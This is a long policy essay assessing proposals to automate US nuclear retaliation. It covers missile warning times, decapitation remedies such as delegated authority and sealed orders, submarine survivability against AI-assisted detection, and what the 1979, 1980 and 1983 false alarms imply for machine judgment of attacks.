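Most stealthy cruise missiles are slow. At 900 kilometers per hour, a missile fired from 500 kilometers offshore would take 33 minutes to arrive, slightly longer than a ballistic missile from Russia. But leaders might not know about it for most of that time, because its launch plume is small and it flies low. A radar antenna 20 meters above flat ground can detect a missile flying at 50 meters from a little under 50 kilometers away, which leaves about three minutes before the missile reaches the radar. Radar on aircraft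 can detect it from farther away, but stealthy shaping reduces the distance at which any radar can detect it.

O'Brien replies that this threat is decades old. During the Cold War, dozens of Soviet attack submarines could have fired cruise missiles at Washington. The danger is one reason the capital has missile interceptors around it and the Pentagon funded JLENS, a failed project that put radars on tethered balloons. Planners also dispersed leaders among fixed and mobile command posts.

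O'Brien's argument is a good answer to the claim that the danger is new, but it does less to show that the danger is tolerable. O'Brien concedes that Washington may always be vulnerable to such an attack. Lowther and McGiffin could respond that newer missiles are harder to detect and can be hidden in shipping containers. Neither side gives a detection range for a current Russian missile approaching the American coast, which would show whether the problem has grown.

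Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with intercontinental range, is the clearest example of a weapon that might arrive without warning but poses little threat to a president's ability to order retaliation. It has no large rocket plume for satellites to detect. Even at 100 kilometers per hour, it would need more than three days to travel 8,000 kilometers, so a president would be short of time only if it went undetected. O'Brien notes that it cannot reach Nebraska and is unlikely to get close enough to Washington to threaten the leadership there. It could destroy a coastal city, a port or a submarine base, but some missile submarines are always at sea.

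O'Brien also considers the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Lowther and McGiffin do not mention. Its range would let it approach from directions that air defense radars cover poorly. He argues that in flight it is about as hard to detect as any other cruise missile.

An automatic system could not respond to any of these weapons until a sensor detected them. If the only warning were three minutes of radar contact, the system would have to classify a few small objects as the start of a nuclear war, or not, using a single kind of sensor. Better radar coverage would help both a president and an automatic system.

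### Weapons that go into orbit

Lowther and McGiffin leave out the fractional orbital bombardment system, which could shorten warning more than any weapon they list. It puts a warhead into low orbit, and a small rocket brings the warhead down before it completes an orbit. The Soviet Union declared one operational in 1968 and began dismantling it in 1982. According to Hays, China tested such a system in July and August 2021. The August weapon reportedly circled the globe and released a glide vehicle.

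Wright and Fetter calculate that an orbital weapon flying at an altitude of 120 kilometers could travel from Russia to Washington in about 18.5 minutes. The missile would carry less than half its usual payload, and part of that would be the rocket that brings the warhead down. Early warning radars can detect a normal ballistic warhead from 4,000 to 5,000 kilometers away, but this one from only about 1,000. Satellites would still detect the launch at once. Wright and Fetter conclude that such an attack would put American leaders under strain but would not leave an attacker confident of preventing retaliation.

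An attack disguised as a satellite launch would be much harder to answer. Officers would see the rocket rise from a known space center and probably dismiss it as harmless. The first sign of an attack would be the engine burn that brings the warheads down. Using the orbits of real Russian and Chinese satellites, Wright and Fetter calculate that one rocket could deliver ten warheads, two for each of five command sites around Washington and Omaha, with seven to nine minutes of warning. Two rockets launched hours apart could reduce the warning time to three to five and a half minutes.

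This scenario best supports Lowther and McGiffin's argument, because sensors would detect the attack and people would probably be too slow to respond, but a machine might be quick enough. The attack would be extraordinarily risky for the country that tried it, though. Governments normally announce space launches at least two days ahead, so an attacker could not easily improvise one in a crisis. The warheads would also have to survive more heat than on an ordinary flight, and testing them for this would probably reveal the plan. Wright and Fetter think a country would consider such a strike only if it already expected an American nuclear attack.

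China's 2021 test does not closely match this scenario. A glide vehicle released from orbit could take more than 20 minutes to reach its target, and Wright and Fetter see no good reason to use one in a surprise attack. But the test indicates that China has much of the technology it would need for a faster weapon.

### How many minutes remain

Wright and Fetter use a minute-by-minute timeline that Blair published in 2019. Satellites detect a missile's plume within about a minute. By minute four, officers must report how confident they are that it is an attack on North America. Reaching the president and the available advisers takes until about minute nine. The head of Strategic Command then briefs the president for a minute, so the president can start weighing the options at about minute ten.

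Carrying out the order also takes time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* gives two minutes for launching land-based missiles and twelve for submarine missiles. Only the land-based missiles have to launch before the attack lands, so the two-minute figure applies. For a 30-minute flight, the president would have 30 − 10 − 2 = 18 minutes to decide.

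That is a generous upper limit, because it leaves no margin for a slow phone connection, a garbled message or the time missiles need to clear their silos. If Blair had a 30-minute flight in mind, his estimate of six minutes implies that everything else takes 24. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives the president two or three minutes at best, so everything else would take at least 27. The table applies the generous allowance of 12 minutes and Blair's implied 24 to each weapon.

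| Attack | Minutes from launch to impact | Left for the president if other steps take 12 | Left if they take 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile from Russia, usual path | 30 | 18 | 6 |
| Glide vehicle from Russia | 25 | 13 | 1 |
| Ballistic missile from Russia, depressed path | 21 | 9 | None |
| Orbital weapon recognized at launch | 18.5 | 6.5 | None |
| Submarine ballistic missile | 15 | 3 | None |
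| Hypersonic cruise missile from near the coast | 6 | None | None |
| Orbital weapon disguised as a satellite | About 3 to 9 from the first sign of attack | None | None |

For most long-range weapons, whether the president has enough time depends more on how long the American procedure takes than on which missile Russia fires. If the other steps take 12 minutes, the president has time to think after any launch from Russia that officers recognize at once. If they take 24 minutes, a glider leaves the president almost no time, but even an ordinary missile leaves only six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin could fairly say that Blair's and Lewis's figures strengthen their case. But those figures point to a problem with launching under attack that existed before any of the new weapons.

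The 12 minutes could also shrink, because five of them are spent reaching the president and advisers, who might already be on the line in a severe crisis. But confirming the attack could take longer. Wright and Fetter write that current doctrine allows a launch under attack only after both satellites and radars have detected the attack. In their example of an orbital weapon with a 20-minute flight, the radars do not detect it until minute 15. A president who waited for radar confirmation would have three minutes left to decide, even though the satellites had reported the launch 14 minutes earlier.

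A machine with responses approved in advance could skip the calls, the briefing and the deliberation. If it still needed four minutes to assess the attack, it could order a launch at minute four, and American missiles could leave at minute six. That would be nine minutes before the impact of a submarine ballistic missile that takes 15 minutes to arrive, but a cruise missile that takes six minutes would hit just as the American missiles left. To launch well before the cruise missile hit, the machine would have to assess the attack faster than officers now do, and probably without waiting for data from a second kind of sensor. The proposal would therefore help most against submarine ballistic missiles, which the United States has faced since the Cold War.

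Some claims about lost time have become more extreme since 2019. Christopher Stone, a former Pentagon space official, writes in the essay collection *Defense Dossier* (Schneider, Sokolski and colleagues, 2026) that AI and hypersonic weapons may in some scenarios shrink decision windows "from minutes to mere seconds." He gives no flight time for such an attack, and no public estimate supports the claim for a missile that satellites detect as it leaves Russia or China. It could be true of a weapon that sensors detected only at the end of its flight, but then even an automatic system would have almost no time to act.

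### Missiles and sensors in 2026

The new weapons have advanced unevenly since Lowther and McGiffin wrote. Pentagon testimony from March 2026, reprinted in *Documentation* (2026), still describes Poseidon and the Burevestnik as in development. Mark Schneider writes in the *Defense Dossier* collection that Russia has not yet fixed the problems with Sarmat, a heavy missile that Putin said in 2018 could attack over either pole. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, other countries are "developing and deploying" orbital bombardment systems, cruise missiles and gliders. That phrase does not distinguish weapons in service from those still in development. Wright and Fetter state that no country has deployed a fractional orbital system since the 1980s.

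Much of China's nuclear buildup is in ordinary ballistic missiles. Gebara (2026) told Congress in April that China had probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel intercontinental missiles. These make a large attack more plausible, but on the usual path they would still take 30 to 35 minutes to arrive. Gebara also described China as moving toward launching on warning, so its leaders may soon face the same shortage of time.

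American missile warning still relies heavily on SBIRS and the older Defense Support Program satellites. According to a January 2026 account by Hays, the Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared satellites are meant to take over that role. Hays also lists the Space Development Agency's Tracking Layer and the Missile Defense Agency's Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor, which would add many more sensors in several orbits so that at least one could keep a glider in view.

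These satellites could recover some of the time lost to gliders, but many of the newer networks have not passed the strict certification for nuclear command that SBIRS has. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to data from uncertified satellites when they decide whether an attack is real. More sensors would help a president only if officers trusted them enough to act on their data. Detecting slow cruise missiles, which have small plumes, would probably still depend mainly on radar.

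Hays also warns of a gap in radar coverage to the south, where the United States closed radars in Georgia and Texas. Wright and Fetter date those closures to 1995 but note that a large radar in Florida, built to watch for the Soviet orbital weapon, still faces south. The gap is therefore partial, and closing it would not remove the threat, because an orbital weapon on a northern route could also avoid current long-range interceptors by flying low.

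### What would settle the dispute

Lowther and McGiffin are right that some attacks would leave a president no time for a considered decision before impact. Missiles fired from close to the coast could do this, as could a disguised orbital attack if an adversary managed to prepare one in secret. But Lowther and McGiffin are wrong to treat Avangard and Poseidon as shortening the president's decision time to a similar degree. O'Brien is right that most of the danger is old, though he overstates his case in saying that a glider gives leaders more warning than an ordinary missile.

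Timed exercises would do the most to settle the remaining questions. The Pentagon presumably knows from its drills how long officers take to assess an attack, reach the president and send an order, and whether 12 minutes or 24 is more accurate. It would also help to know how far from the coast current radars can detect a low-flying Russian cruise missile. If the range is only a few tens of kilometers, spending on sensors would gain more time than a faster decision would.

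A Russian or Chinese flight test of a long-range warhead on a depressed or orbital path would be evidence that the shorter flight times in the table were becoming practical, and American sensors would probably detect it. Data on newer gliders would show whether the HTV-2 is still a fair model, as Cameron Tracy maintains and White disputes. Even a very short flight time would make an automatic launch necessary only if retaliation had to be ordered before the warheads landed. Missile submarines at sea could survive the attack and retaliate later.

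## Does retaliation depend on a fast decision?

A late order matters most for weapons that an attack would destroy on the ground, above all missiles in silos. Parked bombers are just as exposed, but commanders can launch them on a warning without committing to an attack, because the crews can turn back. A missile submarine on patrol gains nothing from an early order, because its crew can fire an hour or a week after the attack.

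Lowther and McGiffin's argument that retaliation may fail because time is short therefore holds for the silo missiles but not for the submarines. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) describes the usual theory, in which each side keeps its silo missiles on high enough alert to launch under attack, which discourages a disarming first strike, and the submarines are "a kind of insurance policy" in case that fails. Sam Winter-Levy, a Carnegie Endowment fellow, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed a single submarine would probably have no meaningful victory.

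In August 2019, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field that a country with secure second-strike forces "can probably absorb some of these variations in speed" because it can always retaliate. This was his main reason for expecting Washington not to build the system. His argument holds as long as enough submarines are safe to do terrible damage, whether or not O'Brien is right about warning times.

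Lowther and McGiffin correctly replied that a second strike means a first strike has already landed somewhere. But ordering retaliation faster would not prevent the first strike. At best it might let the second strike destroy weapons the enemy had held back.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) later predicted more generally that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could escalate a war at machine speed. He admits there is almost no evidence yet to test this. If he is right, the United States has less reason than its rivals to automate, provided its confidence in its second strike is justified.

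### Reaching the submarines

A surviving submarine does not retaliate unless it receives an order, so someone entitled to give the order and a link to the submarine must also survive. This is a better defense of the proposal than the one its authors gave Field, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) makes much the same case for automation.

There is good evidence that command is weaker than the submarines. Hays and Mineiro (2024), in *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications*, report that many of the communication links depend on just six satellites, while Russia and China are developing better anti-satellite weapons. The program to build new satellite terminals for command posts fell more than a decade behind schedule. Replacing analog equipment with digital also gives hackers more ways in. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear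 Decision*, expects that if the president dies before acting, getting a usable decision from a successor "will be very difficult." Winnefeld, a retired admiral, commanded NORAD, served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and had watched many exercises.

Still, an attacker would have to break nearly every route at about the same time. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who joined Winter-Levy in the 80,000 Hours interview, notes that some command bunkers lie about 700 meters underground. The people inside still need a working antenna, however. Lalwani also notes that the curve of the Earth limits how far away radar can track a command aircraft. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack might give an attacker more time, but the attacker could not rehearse it on the real network without seeming to start a war.

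An automatic system would replace the person who gives the launch order, but it would still need communication links to send that order. If it waited until it detected explosions, it would have to use whatever links had survived, just as a surviving general would. Its real advantage would come from launching on warning, because it could then send the order while the network was still intact. Submarine officers would still have to carry out the order unless the United States also automated the submarines.

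### Seven remedies and one attack

The disguised orbital attack that Wright and Fetter describe is a hard test of whether retaliation depends on a fast decision. Suppose warheads destroy the command sites around Washington and Omaha seven minutes after the first sign of an attack. The president, the vice president and most of the cabinet die, and many communications satellites fail. Other missiles are heading for the silos, but several submarines are at sea, unharmed. O'Brien calls his own remedies for such dangers "affordable, well understood" but gives no prices.

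**Airborne and mobile command posts** can restore the link. An E-6B already in the air could do so immediately. One waiting on a runway would have to take off within the seven minutes, and keeping one aloft at all times would require more crews, fuel and probably more aircraft. Truck-mounted posts can be hidden, though Winter-Levy thinks AI may make them easier to track. None of this adds much risk of a mistaken launch. But a flying command post is of little use if nobody aboard or within radio reach has the authority to order retaliation.

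In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) expect large groups of small satellites in low orbit to make nuclear command harder to disable than the few large satellites now in high orbit. Hays and Mineiro worry that the Pentagon may not be giving nuclear requirements enough priority as it shifts to such groups.

**Dispersed successors** would ensure that someone could order retaliation if the president were killed. Most officials in the line of succession work in Washington, so one of them would have to be elsewhere at all times, with an aide, the codes and enough practice to use them. This would cost much less than a new missile, but it would be inconvenient, and a vice president who could never be in the capital with the president would be less useful in the job. If the president were alive but out of contact, a successor might also take charge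 too early, which could leave two people giving orders. The codes could prove that an order was genuine but not who was lawfully president.

O'Brien would also restore in-flight refueling to the next Air Force One so that the president could command from the air for more hours. This would not help in the seven-minute attack, because the president would never reach the aircraft. It would help more in a crisis that built up over days. Refueling also depends on tanker aircraft surviving. The refueling equipment itself is very unlikely to cause a war, although an adversary might interpret a president's departure from Washington as preparation for one.

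**Sealed orders** like Britain's letters of last resort would let submarine captains follow a leader's instructions even if the leader were dead and communications were cut. They cost almost nothing, but adopting them would make the US arsenal less safe, because submarine crews would again need the means to launch without a code from outside, which they gave up in 1997. Britain has four missile submarines and the United States about 14, so more captains could misjudge a silence. The president would also have to write the letter before knowing who the attacker was. But a captain would have days to check, and complete silence from a country with as many transmitters as the United States would be fairly strong evidence of a catastrophe.

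**Delegating launch authority in advance** would let a surviving commander, perhaps aboard the E-6B, order retaliation once the president and all successors were dead or out of reach. It needs no new equipment. Horowitz lists delegation with launch on warning among the less stable postures that fear of fast warfare could encourage. The danger, as Bundy told Kennedy in 1961, is that a subordinate could start a nuclear war alone. A president could reduce this danger by limiting that authority to cases in which nuclear weapons had exploded on American soil, but a commander could still answer a small attack with a huge one.

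**Mobile land-based missiles**, which Lowther and McGiffin offer as an example of a stronger second strike, would not protect the ability to order a launch. If nobody could send the order, the United States would just have more missiles it couldn't use. Winter-Levy says Washington considered them politically unviable because people would not accept nuclear missiles being driven around their cities. Russia and China have mobile missiles but keep them in garrisons in peacetime, as Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* A surprise attack could hit them there. Sending them out during a crisis would protect them, but it could look like preparation for an attack.

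### The delayed order

The Carnegie Endowment, which takes no position of its own on such questions, published Winnefeld's proposal on September 10, 2019, less than four weeks after Lowther and McGiffin's article. Winnefeld starts from two things a president cannot control, whether an attack is real and whether there is time to find out. A president who thinks the only choices are to launch at once or do nothing could make the disastrous mistake of ignoring a real attack or responding to a false alarm.

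Winnefeld would add a third choice, "decide under attack." The president would order a response that began only after a few hours, using submarines, bombers that had already taken off and any silo missiles that survived. If the warning proved false, NC3 would still be working and the president could cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, the response would go ahead. A president who survived would have time to change the plan. An immediate launch would remain possible when the president was certain.

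This remedy makes better use of a few minutes than the others. The president still has to act before the warheads land, but no longer has to be sure. Like the automatic system, it sends the order while the links work, but it leaves the choice with a president who has been told about the particular attack.

Winnefeld sees only one risk and calls its odds minuscule. It would require a false warning and a presidential order, followed by either the loss of the whole command system in peacetime or the sudden incapacity of a president with no successor at hand. Multiplying these small probabilities is valid only if the events are independent. For example, a cyberattack that created the false warning might also damage the links needed to cancel the response.

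He does not discuss a smaller failure that seems more likely. One submarine might receive the order but miss the cancellation because of a broken antenna or a poor signal, and it would then fire even though the rest of the system was working. To reduce this risk, the Navy could repeat the cancellation many times on several frequencies. It could also require a second message before any submarine fired, but then an attack that destroyed the transmitters would prevent retaliation, which is the problem the delayed order was meant to solve.

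The option would need new procedures, a lot of practice and some diplomacy, since Winnefeld wants adversaries to know about it. It would probably fail in the seven-minute attack because, by Blair's timeline, officers need about nine minutes just to bring the president and advisers into the conference.

### Comparing them with a dead hand

The table compares the remedies and the three designs for retaliating without a president under the same attack. In the last column, the warning is the same but there is no attack. Delegation appears once because a human launch after detonation under delegated authority is both a remedy and one of the designs.

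| Measure | If the attack is real | If the warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne command posts | An order can reach the submarines if someone entitled to give it survives | The president decides, as now |
| Dispersed successors | A successor can retaliate if a link survives | The president decides, as now |
| Refueling for Air Force One | No help unless the president is already in the air | The president decides, as now |
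| Sealed orders | Submarines can retaliate without any link, perhaps days later | No launch unless a captain also mistakes a silence |
| Mobile missiles | More weapons may survive, but with no order | Somewhat less pressure to launch |
| Decide under attack | Works only if the president gives the order in time | The president cancels; a boat that misses the message may fire |
| Human launch after detonation, under delegated authority | Works if an authorized officer and a link survive | No explosions, so no authority to launch |
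| Post-detonation automatic launch | Works without any surviving leader but still needs a link | No launch unless sensors also report explosions and contact fails |
| Warning-triggered automatic launch | Works if the machine recognizes the attack in time; may save some silo missiles | An unprovoked nuclear attack if the machine believes the warning |

A post-detonation machine does better than delegated officers only if every officer is dead or unreachable while the machine and its transmitter still work. That could happen, but the machine would probably be in the same kind of bunker or aircraft as the officers. Sealed orders would also work in that situation, and they need no transmitter.

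Of these measures, only the warning-triggered machine could launch the silo missiles before they are destroyed if nobody is left to order it. This would matter a great deal to a country that had only silo missiles. For the United States, it would add warheads to a retaliation that submarines could deliver anyway, at the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Airborne command posts, a successor outside Washington and narrowly limited delegation would together deal with most of the decapitation problem at much lower risk. Sealed orders would deal with more of it, but many Americans might reasonably accept a small chance of failing to retaliate rather than let a submarine captain launch alone.

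### Could AI find the submarines?

This assumes that the submarines can hide. If an enemy could find them, waiting would no longer be safe, and Lowther and McGiffin's argument that retaliation depends on a fast decision would be much stronger.

Most specialists who have studied submarine detection think missile submarines are safe for now. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) expects them to remain reliable second-strike forces for 20 years or more. The range of passive sonar, which picks up a submarine's noise, seems to be shrinking as boats get quieter. Nuclear submarines have such trouble detecting one another that they occasionally collide. Better software can only partly make up for a faint signal, because a program tuned to catch more submarines will also produce more false alarms. American boats can hide in tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean, while Russian and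 Chinese boats stay near home, protected by ships and aircraft.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reaches a similar conclusion after examining quantum sensors, satellites, new sonar and AI. Sanchez finds that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually, and considers it highly unlikely that missile submarines will be threatened in the coming decades. Horowitz adds that underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly, so even watching the narrow passages that some countries' submarines must use would take a huge number of drones.

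The most alarming claim comes from a team under Meng Hao at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute. In August 2025 the team described a submarine-hunting AI system that combines data from sonar buoys, underwater microphones and measurements of the water. The system could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 percent, according to the South China Morning Post. That figure comes from computer simulations in which the system found its target about 95 percent of the time, according to DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025). Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that AI could improve submarine hunting but that a fully networked system seemed an optimistic goal. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, cited by Asia Times, say the result would require many layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data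 on how each target sounds.

Even a real 95 percent might not be enough. If eight submarines were at sea and the hunters had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one, they would have about a 66 percent chance (0.95⁸) of destroying all eight, leaving roughly a one in three chance that at least one survived. A helicopter dropping buoys also has to be in the right area first, and finding that area in the open ocean is the harder part.

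Pimpale argues that an attacker does not need to find every submarine if it can shoot down the missiles from those it misses. In this mid-2030s scenario, AI makes military research and manufacturing so cheap that the leading country can build thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 more in orbit. Pimpale thinks that country might need only two to five years to gain a decisive advantage, and that the weaker side could not adapt fast enough. The argument is qualitative, and every part of the plan would have to work the first time. But Pimpale already appears to have underestimated AI's progress in software. The scenario assumes that AI in 2026 can do programming tasks of about an hour, whereas by late 2026 AI agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Testing sensors in the ocean and launching 100,000 interceptors would be much harder to speed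 up than programming.

Stefanick and Sanchez judge known sensors, while Pimpale considers what much faster engineering could produce, so both views can be right. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) identifies a problem for the United States. Its Columbia-class submarines are meant to serve until late in the century, well beyond Stefanick's 20-year timeframe. Construction of the first formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Erickson (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, expects China's navy to get better at hunting submarines over the next several years, although its submarine force still concentrates on surface ships.

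If Pimpale's scenario came true, launching faster would help little, because the silo missiles that an automatic system saved would face the same interceptors as the submarines' missiles.

### Could AI find mobile launchers?

Mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argued in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) that advanced technology was making the United States and others better able to attack them. Fetter and Sankaran report that one company's 21 imaging satellites can photograph a place six times a day on average, and that the company plans to increase this to 30 times a day. If the passes were evenly spaced, the gap between pictures would fall from four hours to 48 minutes. A truck at 60 kilometers an hour could still travel 48 kilometers in that time.

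AI can sort the pictures much faster than analysts can. However, Lalwani notes that the defender can respond with netting over roads, decoys and tunnels. Horowitz points out that knowing where a launcher is now does not help much if it moves before a weapon arrives. An attacker would also have to track all the launchers at once.

The United States has no mobile launchers, so this evidence mainly weakens the case for building them. It matters more to Russia and China, which rely on them. Horowitz's reasoning implies that a government that feared losing its launchers would be more tempted to automate its response.

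### What the public evidence leaves out

The most useful evidence would be results from realistic exercises showing how often an order reached every submarine after the main command posts and satellites were lost, and how long it took to find a successor and confirm that person's authority. If orders usually got through within a few hours, there would be almost no case for automating the launch to guarantee retaliation. If they often failed, the proposal would be right about the problem with command, even where it is wrong about missiles, and the cheaper remedies would be urgent.

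Nearly all of this is secret, as are the procedures for passing authority to an officer aboard a command aircraft. Stefanick writes that the methods navies use to protect submarines as they leave port are largely a matter of speculation, and Pimpale gives classification as one reason for not attempting a full calculation. Outsiders can check the physics of sonar, the size of the oceans and the delays in Pentagon programs, but not how quiet an American submarine is today or whether it would receive any messages after an attack. Congress could ask a panel with security clearances to review the exercises and publish only its conclusions. The public could then learn whether the weak point is as weak as Lowther and McGiffin fear, without revealing much to an enemy.

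## Can a machine be trusted to recognize an attack?

Critics of automatic launch rely heavily on two false alarms. In November 1979 American computers reported a huge Soviet missile attack, and in September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. CSIS presents both as cases in which human judgment prevented a nuclear war. Both show that warning machines can be badly wrong, but it is less clear that a better machine would have made the same mistakes.

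### 1979: a test program on live screens

On November 9, 1979, the displays at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The same warning appeared at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's main and alternate command centers. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that the pattern was unmistakably that of an attack on command centers, bombers and silos, so nothing on the screens suggested a fault. Bomber crews went to their aircraft, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president on board.

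The warning center contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. Tension with Moscow was low, and some officers had doubted the warning from the start. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, software that simulated a Soviet attack was running as a test of NORAD's computers, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays. The collection corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that after four months of work, investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

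No sensor had detected a launch, so a machine that combined satellite and radar data would have had good reason to dismiss this alarm. But NORAD's computers already processed sensor data for the other command posts, and the false attack appeared in the computers' output. An AI system in the same position could weigh every sensor reading correctly and still act on simulated data that entered at a later stage. People found the error by bypassing the computers and checking directly with the radar sites. An automatic launch system would need a similar outside check, such as a second program on separate hardware that received its own sensor data and could block a launch.

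Part of what the officers did would be easy to automate. On June 3, 1980, a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment began replacing zeros with twos in the messages that told other command posts how many missiles were coming. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more, and bomber crews started their engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), a Senate report, gives three reasons why officers soon disbelieved the data, all of which a fairly simple program could check: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

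### 1983: sunlight on clouds

The Soviet alarm was harder to reject because the satellite had detected something real. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker near Moscow where staff checked warnings from a new satellite system. The system reported one American launch, then others, up to five in all. The alarm came at a tense time, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, as RFE/RL recounts.

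Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstruct what probably happened. The satellite watched the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which normally kept reflected sunlight out of its sensors. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, a missile field in Montana and the satellite lined up, and high clouds reflected enough infrared light to resemble a missile's hot exhaust. As different clouds caught the sun, the system counted more launches.

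Petrov reported the alarm as false, mainly because he expected the United States to start a war with a massive strike, not with five missiles. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* gives two other reasons: he did not trust the new satellites, and the ground radars, which would have picked up the missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since officers there seem to have been calling him for information. If so, other people would still have had to decide whether to launch, and popular accounts are wrong to make him the only obstacle to a nuclear war.

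A machine that combined several sensors could have avoided this mistake too, if it had waited for the radars. The Soviet Union apparently added a backup satellite in a different orbit the next year, so that at least one of the two would always have a view free of reflections. But waiting for radar would cut the warning time from perhaps 30 minutes to at most 15, so designers who wanted a fast response would be tempted to let the machine act on satellites alone.

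Programmers could also write a rule based on Petrov's main reason, that five missiles do not make an attack. The rule would have been useless in 1979, when the screens showed a massive strike. It could also lead the system to dismiss a real attack by a few warheads on command sites, like the one Wright and Fetter describe. The best check in 1980 was whether any sensor had reported a launch, but that would not have been enough in 1983, when a sensor had reported one. Waiting for radar confirmation would have shown that all three alarms were false.

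Radars also make mistakes. According to Hart and Goldwater, a radar at Mount Hebo picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit on October 3, 1979, and generated a false report of a launch and an impact. This may be the alarm described in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, a false report of a submarine missile off the coast of Oregon. That alarm left William Odom, the military assistant to the national security adviser, wondering how to use the four or five minutes before impact. Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree makes false alarms much rarer but not impossible.

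### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate warning system can be wrong most of the times it reports an attack, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Nobody knows the true rates, but suppose, for illustration, that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, that the machine detects every real attack, and that some other signal triggers a false alarm once in 50 years. In 1,000 years the machine would report 20 false attacks and one real one, so only one alarm in 21, or about 5 percent, would be real.

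If the machine launches on every alarm, and false alarms arrive independently at an average rate of one every 50 years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in 30 years is 1 − e^(−30/50), or about 45 percent. The chance of a real attack in the same period is about 3 percent. A higher risk of real attack would make a larger share of the alarms genuine, but it would not lower the 45 percent.

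Whether to launch also depends on the stakes. With 20 false alarms for every real one, launching immediately makes sense only if the benefit in a real attack is more than 20 times the harm of attacking a country that has done nothing. For the United States, the main benefit would be using its silo missiles before they were destroyed, but its submarines could retaliate without them. The harm would include the other country's retaliation.

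If a severe crisis raised the risk of a real attack to a rate of one every ten years, five out of six convincing alarms would be real. But this assumes that false signals would not become more common, and a crisis would probably bring more missile movements, jamming and attempts at deception.

One mistake in 50 years would also be a high standard by Cold War measures. Officers held 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, or about 98 a year, according to Hart and Goldwater. Four alarms in 1979 and 1980 went to a higher-level conference, and none reached the final stage, which would have included the president. At 98 possible threats a year, a machine would face about 4,900 in 50 years and would have to judge all but one correctly, though modern sensors presumably produce fewer doubtful cases.

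The same method gives a much lower risk for a machine that launches only after both nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. Suppose sensors falsely report explosions once in 50 years, and the links to the leadership happen to be down on one in 1,000 of those occasions. If the faults are independent, they would coincide once in 50,000 years. But if whatever caused the false report also cut the links one time in ten, a mistaken launch would happen once in 500 years.

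| Illustrative case | Average time between mistaken launches | Chance of at least one in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning; a convincing false signal once in 50 years | 50 years | 45% |
| Launch on warning; once in 500 years | 500 years | 6% |
| Launch on warning; once in 5,000 years | 5,000 years | 0.6% |
| Launch after detonation; independent faults | 50,000 years | 0.06% |
| Launch after detonation; one cause often produces both faults | 500 years | 6% |

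The table favors a machine that waits for explosions over one that launches on warning, unless the warning machine is extremely good or the waiting machine's two faults often have the same cause. The table leaves out some errors that don't involve false readings. If terrorists exploded a nuclear bomb in Washington, the sensors would correctly report an explosion and the leaders would really be silent. The machine might then launch at whichever country its rules named.

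### Simulated attacks and deceived sensors

Horowitz told Field that an early-warning algorithm would have to learn entirely from simulated data, because no country has attacked another with nuclear missiles. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) still lists the lack of real data among the technical barriers.

The objection is only partly right, because engineers have plenty of real data on missile launches from missile tests and satellite launches. By 1980, American warning satellites were comparing each heat signal with those of earlier Soviet launches. Forden and colleagues credit Russia with an "enviable database of natural phenomena" from more than 15 years of watching for launches. A machine could therefore learn from real examples whether an object is a missile, but it could learn only from simulations whether a group of missiles is a nuclear attack.

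The 1979 alarm shows how a machine could mistake false data for a real attack. The data came from a program that simulated a Soviet attack, and it might have almost perfectly matched what a machine trained on similar simulations had learned.

An enemy might also try to trick the machine into missing a real attack, and a third country or a terrorist group might try to trick it into reporting a false one. Klare warned in 2020 that skilled opponents can fool machine-learning systems and that no amount of spending would make NC3 immune to hacking. Singer writes that AI would have to be extremely hard to manipulate before anyone could trust it with nuclear decisions, and that engineers have found this very difficult to achieve.

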